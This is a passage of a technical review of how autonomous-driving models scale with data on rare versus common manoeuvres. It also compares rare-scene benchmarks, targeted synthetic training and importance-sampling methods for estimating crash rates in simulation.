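The difference in error level is much clearer. With 8,192 hours of data, the error on the two rarer manoeuvres was still nearly twice the error on lane keeping. The fitted floor for lane changes converts to about 1.5 metres, roughly the error on lane keeping with only 16 hours of data. Some of the lane-change error may be unavoidable, since a driver can start a lane change a little earlier or later.

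The small difference between 0.413 and 0.348 means little because such fits are unstable. Fitted to the five smallest datasets, the curve for all manoeuvres together has an exponent of 0.13 and no floor. Adding the sixth dataset raises the exponent to 0.33 and the floor to 0.79 metres. Naumann and colleagues also tested how well curves fitted to at most 2,048 hours predicted the larger runs. For turning, the curve predicted that 2,789 hours would be enough to reach an error that took 8,192. For lane keeping it predicted 4,931 hours, also too few, and for lane changing 10,000, too many. A developer using such curves to decide how much data to collect could underestimate the amount needed by a factor of three for one manoeuvre and be nearly right for another.

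They estimate from all ten datasets that lowering overall error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, while lowering it by another 5% would take about 273,000 hours, or 33 times the existing dataset.

### Rare manoeuvres gain more from a larger network

Some of the flattening came from the size of the network. Naumann and colleagues replaced the image encoder with a larger one, which raised the total from 18.4 million to 31.5 million parameters. The larger network matched the smaller one's best error with 64% less data for lane keeping, 68% less for turning and 78% less for lane changing, so it helped more with rarer manoeuvres. This matches what Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues found in language models. The fitted floors therefore probably depend on this particular network as well as on how predictable drivers are.

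Adding left and right cameras also helped rarer manoeuvres more than common ones. With 512 hours of data, error on turns and lane changes fell by 4 to 5%, while error on lane keeping barely changed. The overall error stayed about the same because turns and lane changes make up only 8.2% of the data. A team that looked only at the average might well have decided the extra cameras were useless.

The measured improvement also depends on the choice of error measure. Besides the distance error, the researchers counted how often the predicted end point was more than two metres off, which they called a miss. According to the fitted curves, misses fell by about 59% over the full range of data and the distance error by about 42%. The exponents are almost the same, 0.396 for the distance and 0.399 for misses, but the floor for misses is lower, at 35% of the highest value compared with 54%.

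### Lane keeping stops improving in simulation

NVIDIA's closed-loop test covered only lane keeping, the most common manoeuvre. The models drove two highway routes with very little traffic in a photorealistic simulator, and the researchers measured the average distance before the vehicle left the road. That distance grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km, even though open-loop error on lane keeping fell by about another 16% as the data grew a further 32-fold.

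Neither enlarging the planning module nor altering the training images to look more like the simulator's removed the plateau. The researchers attribute it partly to imitation learning, because a model doesn't learn from the recordings how to recover from its own small errors. The simulator's images may also still differ too much from real ones. Rarity can't explain this plateau, since the models had thousands of hours of lane keeping to learn from.

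Naumann and colleagues deliberately left out corner cases, which they say would require subjective definitions and special detection methods. Their rarest category is lane changing, an everyday manoeuvre that appears in about one in 33 examples.

### Collisions stop falling before road departures

Jeon and colleagues trained small models, with 1.4 million parameters, on scenes from Waymo's open dataset. The models received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of camera images. The simulator could not handle traffic lights or overpasses, so the researchers removed scenes containing either, which also excluded crashes caused by running a red light. They trained three models at each dataset size and tested them in simulation on new scenes. They did the same with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error in the simulator, but only up to 10,000 scenes.

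| Training scenes | Imitation: hit a vehicle | Imitation: left the road | Reinforcement learning: hit a vehicle | Reinforcement learning: left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3% | 35.2% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| 5,000 | 7.3% | 8.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 20,000 | 6.0% | 7.7% | – | – |
| 40,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% | – | – |
| 80,000 | 7.3% | 6.5% | – | – |

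Between 100 and 5,000 scenes, collisions in the imitation-trained models fell with an exponent of about 0.24 and road departures with one of about 0.36. From 5,000 to 80,000 scenes, departures kept falling slowly, with an exponent of about 0.10, but the collision rate was the same at 80,000 scenes as at 5,000. Jeon and colleagues place the general plateau at around 20,000 scenes. A single failure rate combining both outcomes would have kept improving after 5,000 scenes even though collisions had not. The same could be true of Waymo's closed-loop curve, which combines outcomes.

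The plateau in collision rate isn't certain, because the rate varied widely between models trained on the same number of scenes. The spread was 1.5 percentage points at 80,000 scenes, about a fifth of the average rate, and 3.6 points at 40,000, about half the average. The 80,000-scene spread is close to the 20% assumed earlier for random variation between training runs. This much variation could hide a slow decline with an exponent of up to about 0.1.

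More recordings of the same kind would probably not have helped these models much. When trained on 80,000 scenes, they hit other vehicles in 7.6% of the scenes they had trained on, slightly more often than in new ones, so a lack of those scenes in the data doesn't explain the collisions. The models may be too small, or they may have the same trouble recovering from their own errors as NVIDIA's models. The study can't separate these causes because the network stayed the same size throughout.

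The reinforcement-learning models kept improving, and their collisions fell faster than their road departures, the opposite of the pattern for imitation. With 10,000 scenes they hit another vehicle 2.3% of the time, about a third of the rate for imitation, so the dangerous scenes were not impossible to handle. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports something similar for models that see camera images, where models that practise among copies of themselves overtake imitation-trained ones after about 10 million steps. In one example, an imitation-trained model drives straight into a braking car because the moments just before a stop are rare in its training data.

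### What the models notice before a collision

Jeon and colleagues used linear probes to test what the models represent about other vehicles. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained here to predict from the network's internal activity where a vehicle will be one to four seconds later. If it does better than a classifier trained on the raw input, the network has computed something useful for predicting where that vehicle will go.

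In runs that ended in a collision, the imitation-trained models showed only a weak, diffuse signal two to four seconds before impact. The signal became clearly concentrated on the area close to the model's own car only in the last second. At 50 km/h, even hard braking takes about two seconds to stop a car, so by then the model can usually reduce the force of the crash but not avoid it. The reinforcement-learning models showed a similar late signal, though there were far fewer collisions to analyse.

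More data helped the models ignore distant vehicles, but did not help them reliably tell whether a nearby vehicle was approaching or moving away. Learning to ignore irrelevant vehicles can improve average prediction a lot, but avoiding a crash depends on identifying the vehicle that poses a danger.

The probes also show a difference between common and rare manoeuvres. For vehicles driving straight, the probe's advantage over the raw input peaked at 12.8 percentage points with 10,000 scenes and fell to 11.5 by 80,000. Over the same range, it rose slightly for turning vehicles, from 8.0 to 8.3, and for reversing vehicles from 3.5 to 5.2. It would fit Hutter's order of learning if rarer manoeuvres kept improving after common ones levelled off. But the reversing figures are unstable and the probes predict surrounding vehicles poorly overall, so this evidence is weak.

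When the researchers removed all other vehicles from the scene, the models left the road more often, although an empty road should be easier to drive on. The models had evidently learned a shortcut, relying on other cars to tell where the road goes. The effect shrank as they were trained on more ordinary data.

In the other experiment, the researchers changed a network's internal prediction about another vehicle and checked whether the network's planned path also changed. The imitation-trained model's path changed in 36 of 59 cases. In 16 of the 59, the researchers were correcting a mistaken prediction, and the plan improved in 8 of those 16.

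### Reversing as a rare but easy manoeuvre

The appendix to the probing study repeats the scaling analysis for each type of manoeuvre. Most types fit a power law well, but the researchers describe the fits by their correlation, which measures how closely the results follow the curve, not how steep the curve is. The correlations therefore can't show whether rare manoeuvres improve more slowly.

The absence of reversing collisions from 5,000 scenes onwards is weak evidence, because fewer than 690 of the 69,000 validation trajectories involve reversing. By the rule of three, 100 reversing cases without a collision would show only that the collision rate is below about 3%, and 690 would lower that bound only to about 0.4%.

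Still, the models seem to have learned to plan their own reversing from very few examples. With 100 training scenes, a probe of the model's planned path beat the raw input by 12 percentage points on reversing. With 500 scenes, the advantage was 54 points. Those 500 scenes contain about 3,000 vehicle trajectories, so fewer than 30 were examples of reversing if it had its usual share. Turning is much more common, but the advantage there rose only from 2 to 4 points. The difference is partly because the raw input is a poor guide to reversing, which leaves more room for improvement. A vehicle reversing slowly is also fairly predictable once the model has recognised the manoeuvre.

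### Smaller exponents or worse levels

The evidence that models perform worse on rare driving is stronger than the evidence that they improve more slowly on it with scale. In NVIDIA's study, the rarer manoeuvres had about twice the error of lane keeping at every late stage of training, but only lane changing improved more slowly over the whole range, and even it kept pace over the last doubling. In Li Auto's held-out experiment, the missing types caught up with similar ones. The two types in its targeted experiment can't show that models do worse on rare scenes in general, because Li Auto picked them for their poor results. Frequency alone is a poor guide to how quickly a model learns a type of driving. Reversing, for example, is rare but seems to cause few problems.

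Other work also finds that scaling curves differ between kinds of data. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) divided a dataset into domains and estimated how much data from each one improved a set of driving metrics. It then repeatedly added data from the domain with the largest expected gain. This outperformed other ways of choosing data while using up to 80% less of it, which would hardly be possible if every domain had the same curve. But the curves describe each domain's effect on an overall score, so the method would add more data about a rare danger only if doing so improved that score.

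The larger gap in these studies may be between predicting well and driving safely. NVIDIA's models stopped improving in simulation while their open-loop error kept falling, and the collision rate in Jeon's study levelled off while road departures declined. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports that extra training greatly improved the open-loop results of the driving model UniAD but lowered its collision rate only from 66.7% to 65.2%. Collisions with stationary objects became less common, while frontal and side collisions became slightly more common.

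Counting collisions can also hide how serious they are. In the self-play study, the driving model DrivoR did better than its self-play counterpart in the "Extreme" tier of tests, but its collisions happened at an average of 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the counterpart. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the same vehicle would have about seven times as much energy at the higher speed.

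None of these studies measures ordinary scaling on events nearly as rare as a crash. Li Auto's merge accounts for 643 of 2 million demonstrations, or about one in 3,100, but its only curve comes from the targeted experiment. Li Auto could measure ordinary scaling for each scenario type without training new models, because its existing ones cover a 400-fold range of data in which every type keeps the same share. With 57 test demonstrations per type, and assuming that errors vary between demonstrations by about as much as their average, the margin of error on each type's open-loop exponent would be roughly ±0.06. That would be small enough to tell whether any of the 23 types improves at half the average rate.

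## Rare scenes as tests and as training data

A random sample of driving contains too few rare scenes for a useful score on each type, so several groups have built test sets that consist almost entirely of them. These sets make rare failures much easier to count, but the results depend on how the researchers chose the scenes. An average over rare scenes can also hide collisions, just as an average over all driving can.

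Other groups have trained models on rare scenes, both real and synthetic. Some compare the improvement with what additional routine driving data would have brought, which gives a rough idea of how much of that data a targeted scene can replace.

### How Waymo chooses its scenes

WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of unusual scenes, contains 4,021 clips in 11 categories, including construction zones, cut-ins, cyclists and debris. For most categories, Xu and colleagues found clips by applying rules to labels that Waymo's software had already attached to its driving logs. The rules cover scenes such as a nearby cyclist losing control or a car in the next lane cutting in aggressively. To find unusual objects, the researchers searched the logs with Google's Gemini model.

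These rules select scenes by what happens on the road, whether or not any particular model fails there, so they don't favour one model over another. However, they can only find what the labelling software recognised. A hazard the software missed would probably stay out of the dataset unless the Gemini search or a person found it.

Reviewers also mark the moment from which a model has to predict the next five seconds. They choose the earliest frame in which the danger is visible and the recorded vehicle has already started to react. The model receives the vehicle's positions, speeds and accelerations over the previous four seconds, which may reveal that the vehicle was braking. The test therefore measures how well a model chooses a response more than whether it notices the danger in time, which the models in Jeon's study had trouble doing.

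### Human ratings instead of distances

To allow for more than one reasonable response, Xu and colleagues had raters grade three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A path loses two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency, and raters can deduct more at their discretion. A prediction close to one of these paths receives that path's rating, and one further away receives

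rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0),

where d is the distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance. For paths that start at 40 km/h or more, the allowance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. After five seconds it is 1.8 and 7.2 metres. The model gets the best result from the three paths, averaged over the two times, and never less than 4.

The score doesn't include a collision check. Suppose a path rated 10 passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, five seconds into the prediction. A predicted path 1.5 metres closer to the cyclist would hit them and could still score 10.

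The minimum of 4 also limits how much a crash can lower a model's score. The test set has 1,505 scenes. If the final score is their plain average, crashing in 15 more scenes lowers it by at most 0.06 points. The detailed leaderboard entries range from about 7.5 to 8.0, so a model with more crashes could easily rank higher.

### Whether the two measures rank models alike

Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between displacement error and human ratings across 19 submissions to Waymo's leaderboard. The model WayNet had one of the lowest errors but a much lower rating than most, while HMVLM had a higher error than many other models but one of the best ratings.

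The choice of measure also matters in training. Two leaderboard models, Poutine and AutoVLA, were trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Poutine was rewarded for its human-rating score, which is also the test's measure, and scored 7.986 on the test. AutoVLA was rewarded for low displacement error and scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues think the reward was the main reason for the difference, but the models also had different training data, and a model trained on the test's own measure should be expected to do well on it.

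Results on a second dataset give a different impression. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 scenes recorded over two years in cities, in suburbs and on highways. The paper's multi-manoeuvre score compares a prediction with several reference paths, both good and bad. The 13 models in its results rank in almost the same order by this score as by mean distance error, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

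The likely explanation is that these 13 models vary far more in quality than the competition entries on Waymo's leaderboard. Their mean errors range from 2.5 to 22 metres, so almost any sensible measure would separate the best from the worst. Neighbouring models in a scaling study may be as close in quality as the leaderboard entries, and then the choice of measure could decide which one appears safer.

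Wagner and colleagues also compared both measures with a single model's closed-loop driving scores, scene by scene. The correlation was 0.59 for the multi-manoeuvre score and −0.45 for distance error (negative because a larger error is worse). This means the multi-manoeuvre score accounts for about 35% of the variation in closed-loop results and distance error for about 20%, so neither could replace a closed-loop test.

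### A broader definition of "long tail"

*KITScenes LongTail* defines rarity in its dataset relative to nuScenes, an older public dataset. It treats the most common conditions and manoeuvres, up to a cumulative share of 80%, as ordinary and the rest as long-tail. Night driving counts as long-tail because about 88% of nuScenes was recorded in daylight, yet it is about 400 times as common in nuScenes as Waymo's rare scenes are in Waymo's driving logs. The KITScenes dataset also includes some ordinary driving at intersections. A model could therefore do well on the KITScenes test and badly on Waymo's, or the reverse.

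Wagner and colleagues tested two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. From version 1.5 to version 2, mean distance error fell by 24%, from 3.30 to 2.51 metres, while the multi-manoeuvre score rose by only 8%, from 4.69 to 5.06. These are successive generations of the model, so the improvement can't be credited to size alone. The scores also pool all scene types, so they don't show whether the new version improved less on rare scenes than on common ones.

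The study concludes that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes than other driving models. That is true of Alpamayo and OneVL, but AutoVLA, which also reasons, scored below UniAD and DMAD, two older systems that don't.

The models' planned paths also often differed from their written reasoning, in 50 to 97% of scenes depending on the model. Alpamayo 2 planned best but carried out everything in its reasoning only 14% of the time. When the path and the reasoning disagreed, the written action was usually better, and converting it directly into a path typically improved the result. So in at least some failures in unusual scenes, the model can describe a better response than the one it plans, and collecting more recordings of such scenes may not be the cheapest remedy.

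### Scenes chosen because a model failed

Many rare-scene tests consist of scenes that an existing model handled badly. A new model can appear better on such a test by luck alone, as the earlier example of borderline scenes showed.

This kind of selection can also change the shape of a scaling curve. Suppose three models of increasing size are equally good, and each independently has an even chance of failing in any of 100 borderline scenes. If the test consists of the scenes where the smallest model failed, that model fails in all 50 or so, while the other two fail in about 25 each. The curve shows a large early improvement followed by a plateau. If the test consists of the scenes where the largest model failed, the curve is flat at first and then failures double.

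*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports results on a test set of this kind, made up of 616 generated scenes in which at least one of two existing planners either failed or passed within 4.6 metres of the vehicle causing the danger. Including near misses reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Training on 1,121 other generated scenes lowered the failure rate from 36.8% to 34.0%, and some of that small improvement may come from how the researchers chose the test scenes.

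Comparing two retrained planners is fairer, since neither was used to choose the scenes. One trained on the 1,121 scenes and the other on 101 scenes from a rival method, repeated often enough to make up the same share of the training data. The second failed about 11 percentage points more often. It also did worse than it would have with no generated scenes, so repeating a few rare scenes can evidently make a model worse.

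### Practising on reconstructed failures

*World Engine* (2026), by Li, Chen and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and other institutions, directly compares targeted training with adding more ordinary data. It combines imitation and reinforcement learning, as Waymo researchers did in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) to make driving more robust in challenging scenarios. World Engine adds a way to produce such scenarios in large numbers.

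The process starts with a model trained by imitation on about 52,000 scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset. The researchers compare the model's plan for each scene with the recorded traffic and keep the scenes where the car would hit something or leave the road. They found 5,340 such scenes, about a tenth of the total. As in Jeon's study, the model had trouble even with scenes from its own training data.

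Next, the researchers rebuild each of these scenes in 3D for a simulator, much as Li Auto's team did, and alter the traffic. One method moves the destinations of nearby road users by up to a metre. Another picks one of the vehicles closest to the model's car and sends it to where the model's car is heading. The researchers then train the model in these scenes by reinforcement learning. Its reward drops to zero if it causes a collision with a moving road user or leaves the road, and it is penalised for straying far from the behaviour it learned by imitation.

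The test uses 288 scenes from separate recordings, chosen because baseline models were likely to fail in them. A model succeeds if it drives for four simulated seconds without colliding or leaving the road. The success rate rose from 73.66% to 88.89%, so failures fell from about 76 to 32, a difference too large to explain by chance.

Selection bias is also an unlikely explanation, because Li and colleagues tested several other kinds of extra training on the same scenes. The open-loop columns below show 100 minus each model's composite score. That score is zero if the planned path leaves the drivable area or causes a collision with a moving road user, and otherwise combines progress, time to collision and comfort.

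| Extra training | Ordinary scenes: open-loop shortfall | Rare scenes: open-loop shortfall | Rare scenes: closed-loop failures | Rare scenes: progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 52.9 | 26.3% | 46.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on ordinary recordings | 12.3 | 50.6 | 30.4% | 51.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on rare recordings | 11.5 | 40.8 | 26.7% | 51.9 |
| Replays of synthetic rare scenes | 17.4 | 37.3 | 12.8% | 32.5 |
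| Practice in rare scenes, traffic not altered | 11.5 | 38.1 | 22.0% | 56.7 |
| Full World Engine method | 11.1 | 40.2 | 11.1% | 47.7 |

If the choice of scenes had produced the improvement, training on ordinary recordings should also have helped, but failures rose slightly. That rise could be chance. Training on ordinary recordings reduced the open-loop shortfall by 14% on ordinary scenes and 4% on rare ones, so in this case the average improved faster than the tail.

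Real recordings of rare scenes helped much more in the open-loop test, where they cut the rare-scene shortfall by 23%, but they made no difference to closed-loop failures. A developer could therefore see a clear improvement on an open-loop test made up entirely of rare scenes and still have a model that crashes as often as before.

Replays of synthetic scenes halved the failures, but the progress score fell by about 30% and ordinary driving got worse. Much of the drop in failures may have come from driving less far in the four seconds. The full method kept progress close to its original level. Compared with practice in unaltered traffic, it cut the failure rate from 22.0% to 11.1% but also lowered the progress score from 56.7 to 47.7.

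Some of the World Engine model's improvement may also come from adapting to how the simulator's images look. It had trained on rendered images, which the closed-loop test also used, whereas the original model had trained on real camera images.

### The claim of 14 times more data

Li and colleagues also trained models by imitation alone on between 12,000 and 103,000 scenes. With more data, performance improved steadily on ordinary scenes, but the improvement tailed off on rare ones. This is one of the few direct comparisons of ordinary and rare scenes within a single series of models, and it suggests that performance on rare scenes does lag behind as training data grows.

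The evidence is weaker than it looks. The data covers only an eightfold range, and the rare scenes were chosen from those where baseline models tended to fail. If one of the larger models on the curve helped to choose them, it would score artificially low on them, and the curve would flatten even if performance were improving as fast on rare scenes as on ordinary ones. The original model passed almost three-quarters of the chosen scenes in the closed-loop test, so many may have been borderline.

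The World Engine model, which started from 52,000 scenes, beat the model trained on all 103,000. To estimate how much ordinary data would match it, the researchers extended the curve for closed-loop success until it reached the World Engine result. The project's web page and a caption in the paper give the estimate as 14 times more training data, but the paper's main text gives it as about ten times.

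Fourteen times the original dataset is about 720,000 scenes, seven times as many as the largest model in the experiment had. Suppose the failure rate follows a power law with no floor. Bringing it down from 26.3% to 11.1% with 14 times the data then requires an exponent of

ln(26.3/11.1) / ln 14 = 0.33.

With 288 test scenes and an eightfold range of data, the margin on such an exponent would be about ±0.13 if each model were tested on separate scenes. Matching World Engine would take about seven times the data at the upper end of that margin and about 80 times at the lower end. Using the same scenes for every model narrows the margin, but random differences between training runs widen it.

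If ordinary data could never bring the failure rate below a floor of 15%, no amount of it would match World Engine, and "14 times" would be far too low. The researchers' observation that rare-scene performance levels off suggests there may be such a floor. They measured directly that targeted training beat doubling the data, but the multiple of 14 depends on how the curve continues outside the range they tested.

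It is also unclear whether repeating this training would bring further gains. Li and colleagues found that several rounds tended to destabilise their 58-million-parameter model, and they suggest that a larger network might be more stable.

### Huawei's production system

Huawei applied the same method to a driving model trained on more than 80,000 hours of recordings. The extra training used a million generated clips mixed with five million ordinary ones and took 15,000 processor-hours, compared with 40,000 for the original training. Huawei then ran the model with and without the extra training in closed-loop simulation on the vehicle's own computer.

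| Type of test | Scenarios | Event | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving objects | −13.2% |
| Ordinary driving | 10,986 | Collisions with stationary objects | −20.0% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions at intersections | −24.1% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Collisions with the vehicle cutting in | −45.5% |
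| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Short time to collision | −13.4% |

The project page reports a 45.5% drop in collision rates, but that is the largest of the six changes and applies only to cut-ins. Most of the other improvements on rare scenes were no larger than those on ordinary driving. The percentages are also hard to judge without the underlying numbers. A drop from 110 collisions to 60 is a 45.5% reduction, but so is a drop from 11 to 6, which could easily be chance.

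Huawei also tested the system on about 200 km of roads in Shanghai. The retrained model needed no human intervention and the original needed one, when it accelerated as a car in the next lane started to merge. If the models were equally good, a single intervention would still have a 50% chance of happening with the original. By the rule of three, 200 km without an intervention gives 95% confidence only that the model needs one less often than about every 67 km. The road test is far too short to show that the improvement carries over to real vehicles, although *World Engine* presents it as evidence of this.

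### What synthetic scenes leave out

Other studies confirm that training on synthetic dangerous scenes can help, though the benefit varies a lot. In *CriticalScenes*, extra training barely changed UniAD's collision rate but cut that of another model, SparseDrive, from 52.7% to 28.2%, though SparseDrive's displacement error got worse.

SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of candidate paths, which the researchers had also enlarged from 18 to 27. The larger set alone raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the training. Detection of the dangerous road user rose only from 93.5% to 96.7%, which suggests that the model mostly learned to respond better to road users it could already detect.

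The size of the improvement depends on the starting point, and published starting points differ. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a 28.0% collision rate for SparseDrive on the same simulator test, NeuroNCAP, before any such training. *CriticalScenes* reports about the same rate after training, though the two papers may have used different settings.

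The same paper cites tests in which leading models collided up to 26 times as often in generated adversarial scenes as in the standard nuScenes evaluation. This ratio doesn't give their crash rate on the road, because nobody knows how often such scenes occur there.

Generated scenes also inherit gaps from the recordings used to train the model. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that driving data consist almost entirely of encounters that ended safely, partly because drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they escalate. A world model, which learns from recordings to predict how a scene will unfold, therefore has few examples to learn from of what happens when nobody gives way. It may predict that the other driver will brake in time, as other drivers nearly always did in the data, and so make a dangerous plan look safe.

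World Engine is similarly limited to finding types of danger that already appear in the logs. In the simplest learning model, varying a recorded scene therefore does not help with unrecorded types. It can help only if skills carry over from one type to another, as they seemed to in Li Auto's held-out experiment. World Engine's simulated traffic is also less realistic for pedestrians and cyclists, which might explain why Huawei's improvement was smaller for them than for cut-ins.

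### Training on the worst scenario

World Engine changes which scenes a model is trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye propose changing the training objective too. They object to minimising average loss because rare failures barely affect it.

Their alternative, "scenario boosting", minimises the loss on whichever type of scenario is currently the worst:

minimise over models: max over s of (average loss on variations of scenario s).

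The formula doesn't include how often the scenario occurs. The idea comes from boosting, an older machine-learning technique that repeatedly gives more weight to examples a model gets wrong. A mislabeled example can badly distort ordinary boosting because the model can never get it right, so the example keeps gaining weight. Averaging over many variations of a scenario greatly reduces the effect of a single bad label.

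Mobileye's software agent, Meteor, looks for these scenarios. It examines the model's failures and proposes an explanation, for example that the model misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches an indexed collection of driving recordings for other scenes that match. If the model does significantly worse on them than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds the scenes to the training data. If there are too few recordings, it can generate video.

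Ambiguous scenes are a problem for this objective. At a junction where drivers choose among four exits with equal probability, and nothing in the scene reveals which, no model can bring the average loss below ln 4, or about 1.39. A dangerous scene with a loss of 1.0 that training could reduce would never be the worst scenario, because the junction's loss would always be higher. Averaging over variations doesn't help, since every variation is equally ambiguous. Meteor's check wouldn't exclude the junction either if the junction's loss were well above average. The objective would need to subtract the unavoidable part of the loss or count collisions instead.

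It also leaves out both weights in the sum for crash risk, p_s (how common a scenario is) and w_s (how dangerous it is). A harmless scene that occurs once in a billion miles could therefore take priority over a common cause of serious crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave out frequency deliberately, because they consider it unacceptable for a failure to recur whenever the same situation arises, even if that situation is very rare. That safety standard is reasonable, but meeting it doesn't necessarily minimise the number of people hurt.

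World Engine's results support the general approach of finding failures and training on variations of them. They don't test Mobileye's objective, because World Engine optimises an average reward over its chosen scenes. Mobileye's post gives examples of scenes that Meteor found, but no failure rates from before and after training on them.

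## Simulation that makes rare failures frequent

Unlike a set of hard scenes, a simulator with realistic traffic can give a crash rate, because dangerous situations arise in it about as often as they do on the road. But failures are then so rare that a test needs an enormous number of runs. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making danger more common in the simulator and then correcting the estimated crash rate for that change.

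### The cost of plain simulation

If a model fails in a fraction μ of runs, N runs produce about μN failures, so by the same square-root rule as for road crashes,

relative standard error ≈ 1/√(μN).

Measuring a failure rate with an error of 10% takes 100 failures. At one failure per million runs, that means 100 million runs, or about 63 years of driving if each run lasts 20 seconds. A scaling study needs more, because distinguishing an exponent of 0.19 from one of 0.09 took nearly 400 failures at the smaller data size, which would mean nearly 400 million runs.

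### How importance sampling works

Let f(x) be the probability of situation x in normal traffic, and let I(x) be 1 if the model fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

μ = Σ f(x) I(x).

Suppose the simulator instead draws situations from a different distribution, g(x), in which danger is more common. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × I(x).

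So the tester can run the altered simulator and count each failure as f(x)/g(x) failures instead of one. This ratio is the failure's weight.

Suppose another car cuts in aggressively in one run in 10,000, and the model crashes in 1% of those runs and in no others. Its crash rate is one in a million. If the tester makes aggressive cut-ins a thousand times more common, so that they happen in one run in ten, the model crashes about 100 times in 100,000 runs. The tester counts each crash as a thousandth of a crash, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.001 / 100,000, or one in a million.

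Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, state that the method is unbiased only if the altered simulator can produce every situation in which the model could fail in normal traffic. They also describe the ideal distribution, which contains only failures, in their natural proportions. Every failure then has a weight of exactly μ, so a single run gives the right answer, but nobody can build this distribution without already knowing μ.

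A less extreme ideal is a simulator in which the model fails in 1% of runs and all failures have the same weight. If the true rate is one in a million, that weight is 1/10,000. Observing a hundred failures then takes about 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

Sarkar and Czarnecki came close to that saving for a simple cut-in, with a method about 10,000 times faster than plain simulation. They varied only the other car's speed and the gap it left. Longer scenes with more vehicles are much harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for everything the tester altered. Suppose each altered variable that has no bearing on the crash raises the average squared weight by 10%. Ten such variables would multiply the number of runs needed by 2.6, and a hundred by about 14,000.

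### An adaptive search on a simulated highway

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested complete driving models on a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Neural networks trained to imitate drivers in recorded highway traffic controlled the five other vehicles on the road. Between runs, the simulator varied 404 of the network weights to produce different driving styles. It also varied each vehicle's starting position, angle and speed.

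O'Kelly and colleagues searched for dangerous runs using a continuous measure, the shortest time to collision (TTC) during a run, because a search that looks only for crashes has no guidance until it finds one. Their search used the cross-entropy method. It ran 5,000 simulations, selected the 1% with the shortest TTC, and shifted the starting conditions and driving styles towards those runs, giving more weight to those more likely in normal traffic. It then repeated the process. The search came to favour simulations in which other vehicles boxed in the tested car and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster.

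The results below are for a model that drives mainly by laser scanner. They give the number of runs per million in which the TTC fell below each threshold, with standard errors.

| TTC threshold | Plain simulation, 1.3 million runs | Plain simulation, 100,000 runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
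| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report a speed-up of 2 to 20 times, based on how many more dangerous events the altered simulator produced. Importance sampling halved the error at 0.15 seconds, which would otherwise take about four times as many runs, but made no difference to the error at 0.20 seconds, where the events are more common.

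These comparisons exclude the search, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Plain simulation with all 600,000 runs would have had a smaller error at every threshold in the table. However, the experiment also served to tune the method, and the search for a second, camera-based model took only 20,000 runs. For that model, the method needed fewer runs than plain simulation for all but the most common events, even with the search included.

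The estimates are a little worrying because they may be too low. At 0.19 seconds, importance sampling gave a rate 19% below that of the long plain simulation, a gap of 2.5 standard errors. For the camera-based model, all four estimates were between 33% and 56% below those from plain simulation. The thresholds overlap and the plain estimates are noisy, so chance may explain much of this. But importance sampling that rarely samples some kinds of danger would also usually give estimates that are too low.

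### Changing one vehicle at one moment

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided altering hundreds of variables by leaving most of the traffic unchanged. Every second, each simulated vehicle makes one of 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations), with probabilities taken from recorded driving. The simulator changes these probabilities only at critical moments, and only for the vehicles that pose the danger. The researchers point out that crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of US road deaths in 2018, so altering a few manoeuvres should be enough to cause most kinds of crash.

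The new odds depend on how likely a manoeuvre is and how dangerous it is:

new probability of a manoeuvre ∝ normal probability × chance of a crash after it.

Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard with a probability of 0.1%, and the tested car then crashes 1% of the time. Otherwise, the chance of a crash is 0.001%. The two cases contribute almost equally to the overall crash rate, so the simulator makes the driver brake hard half the time. Crashes become about 250 times more common, and each crash after hard braking gets a weight of 0.002.

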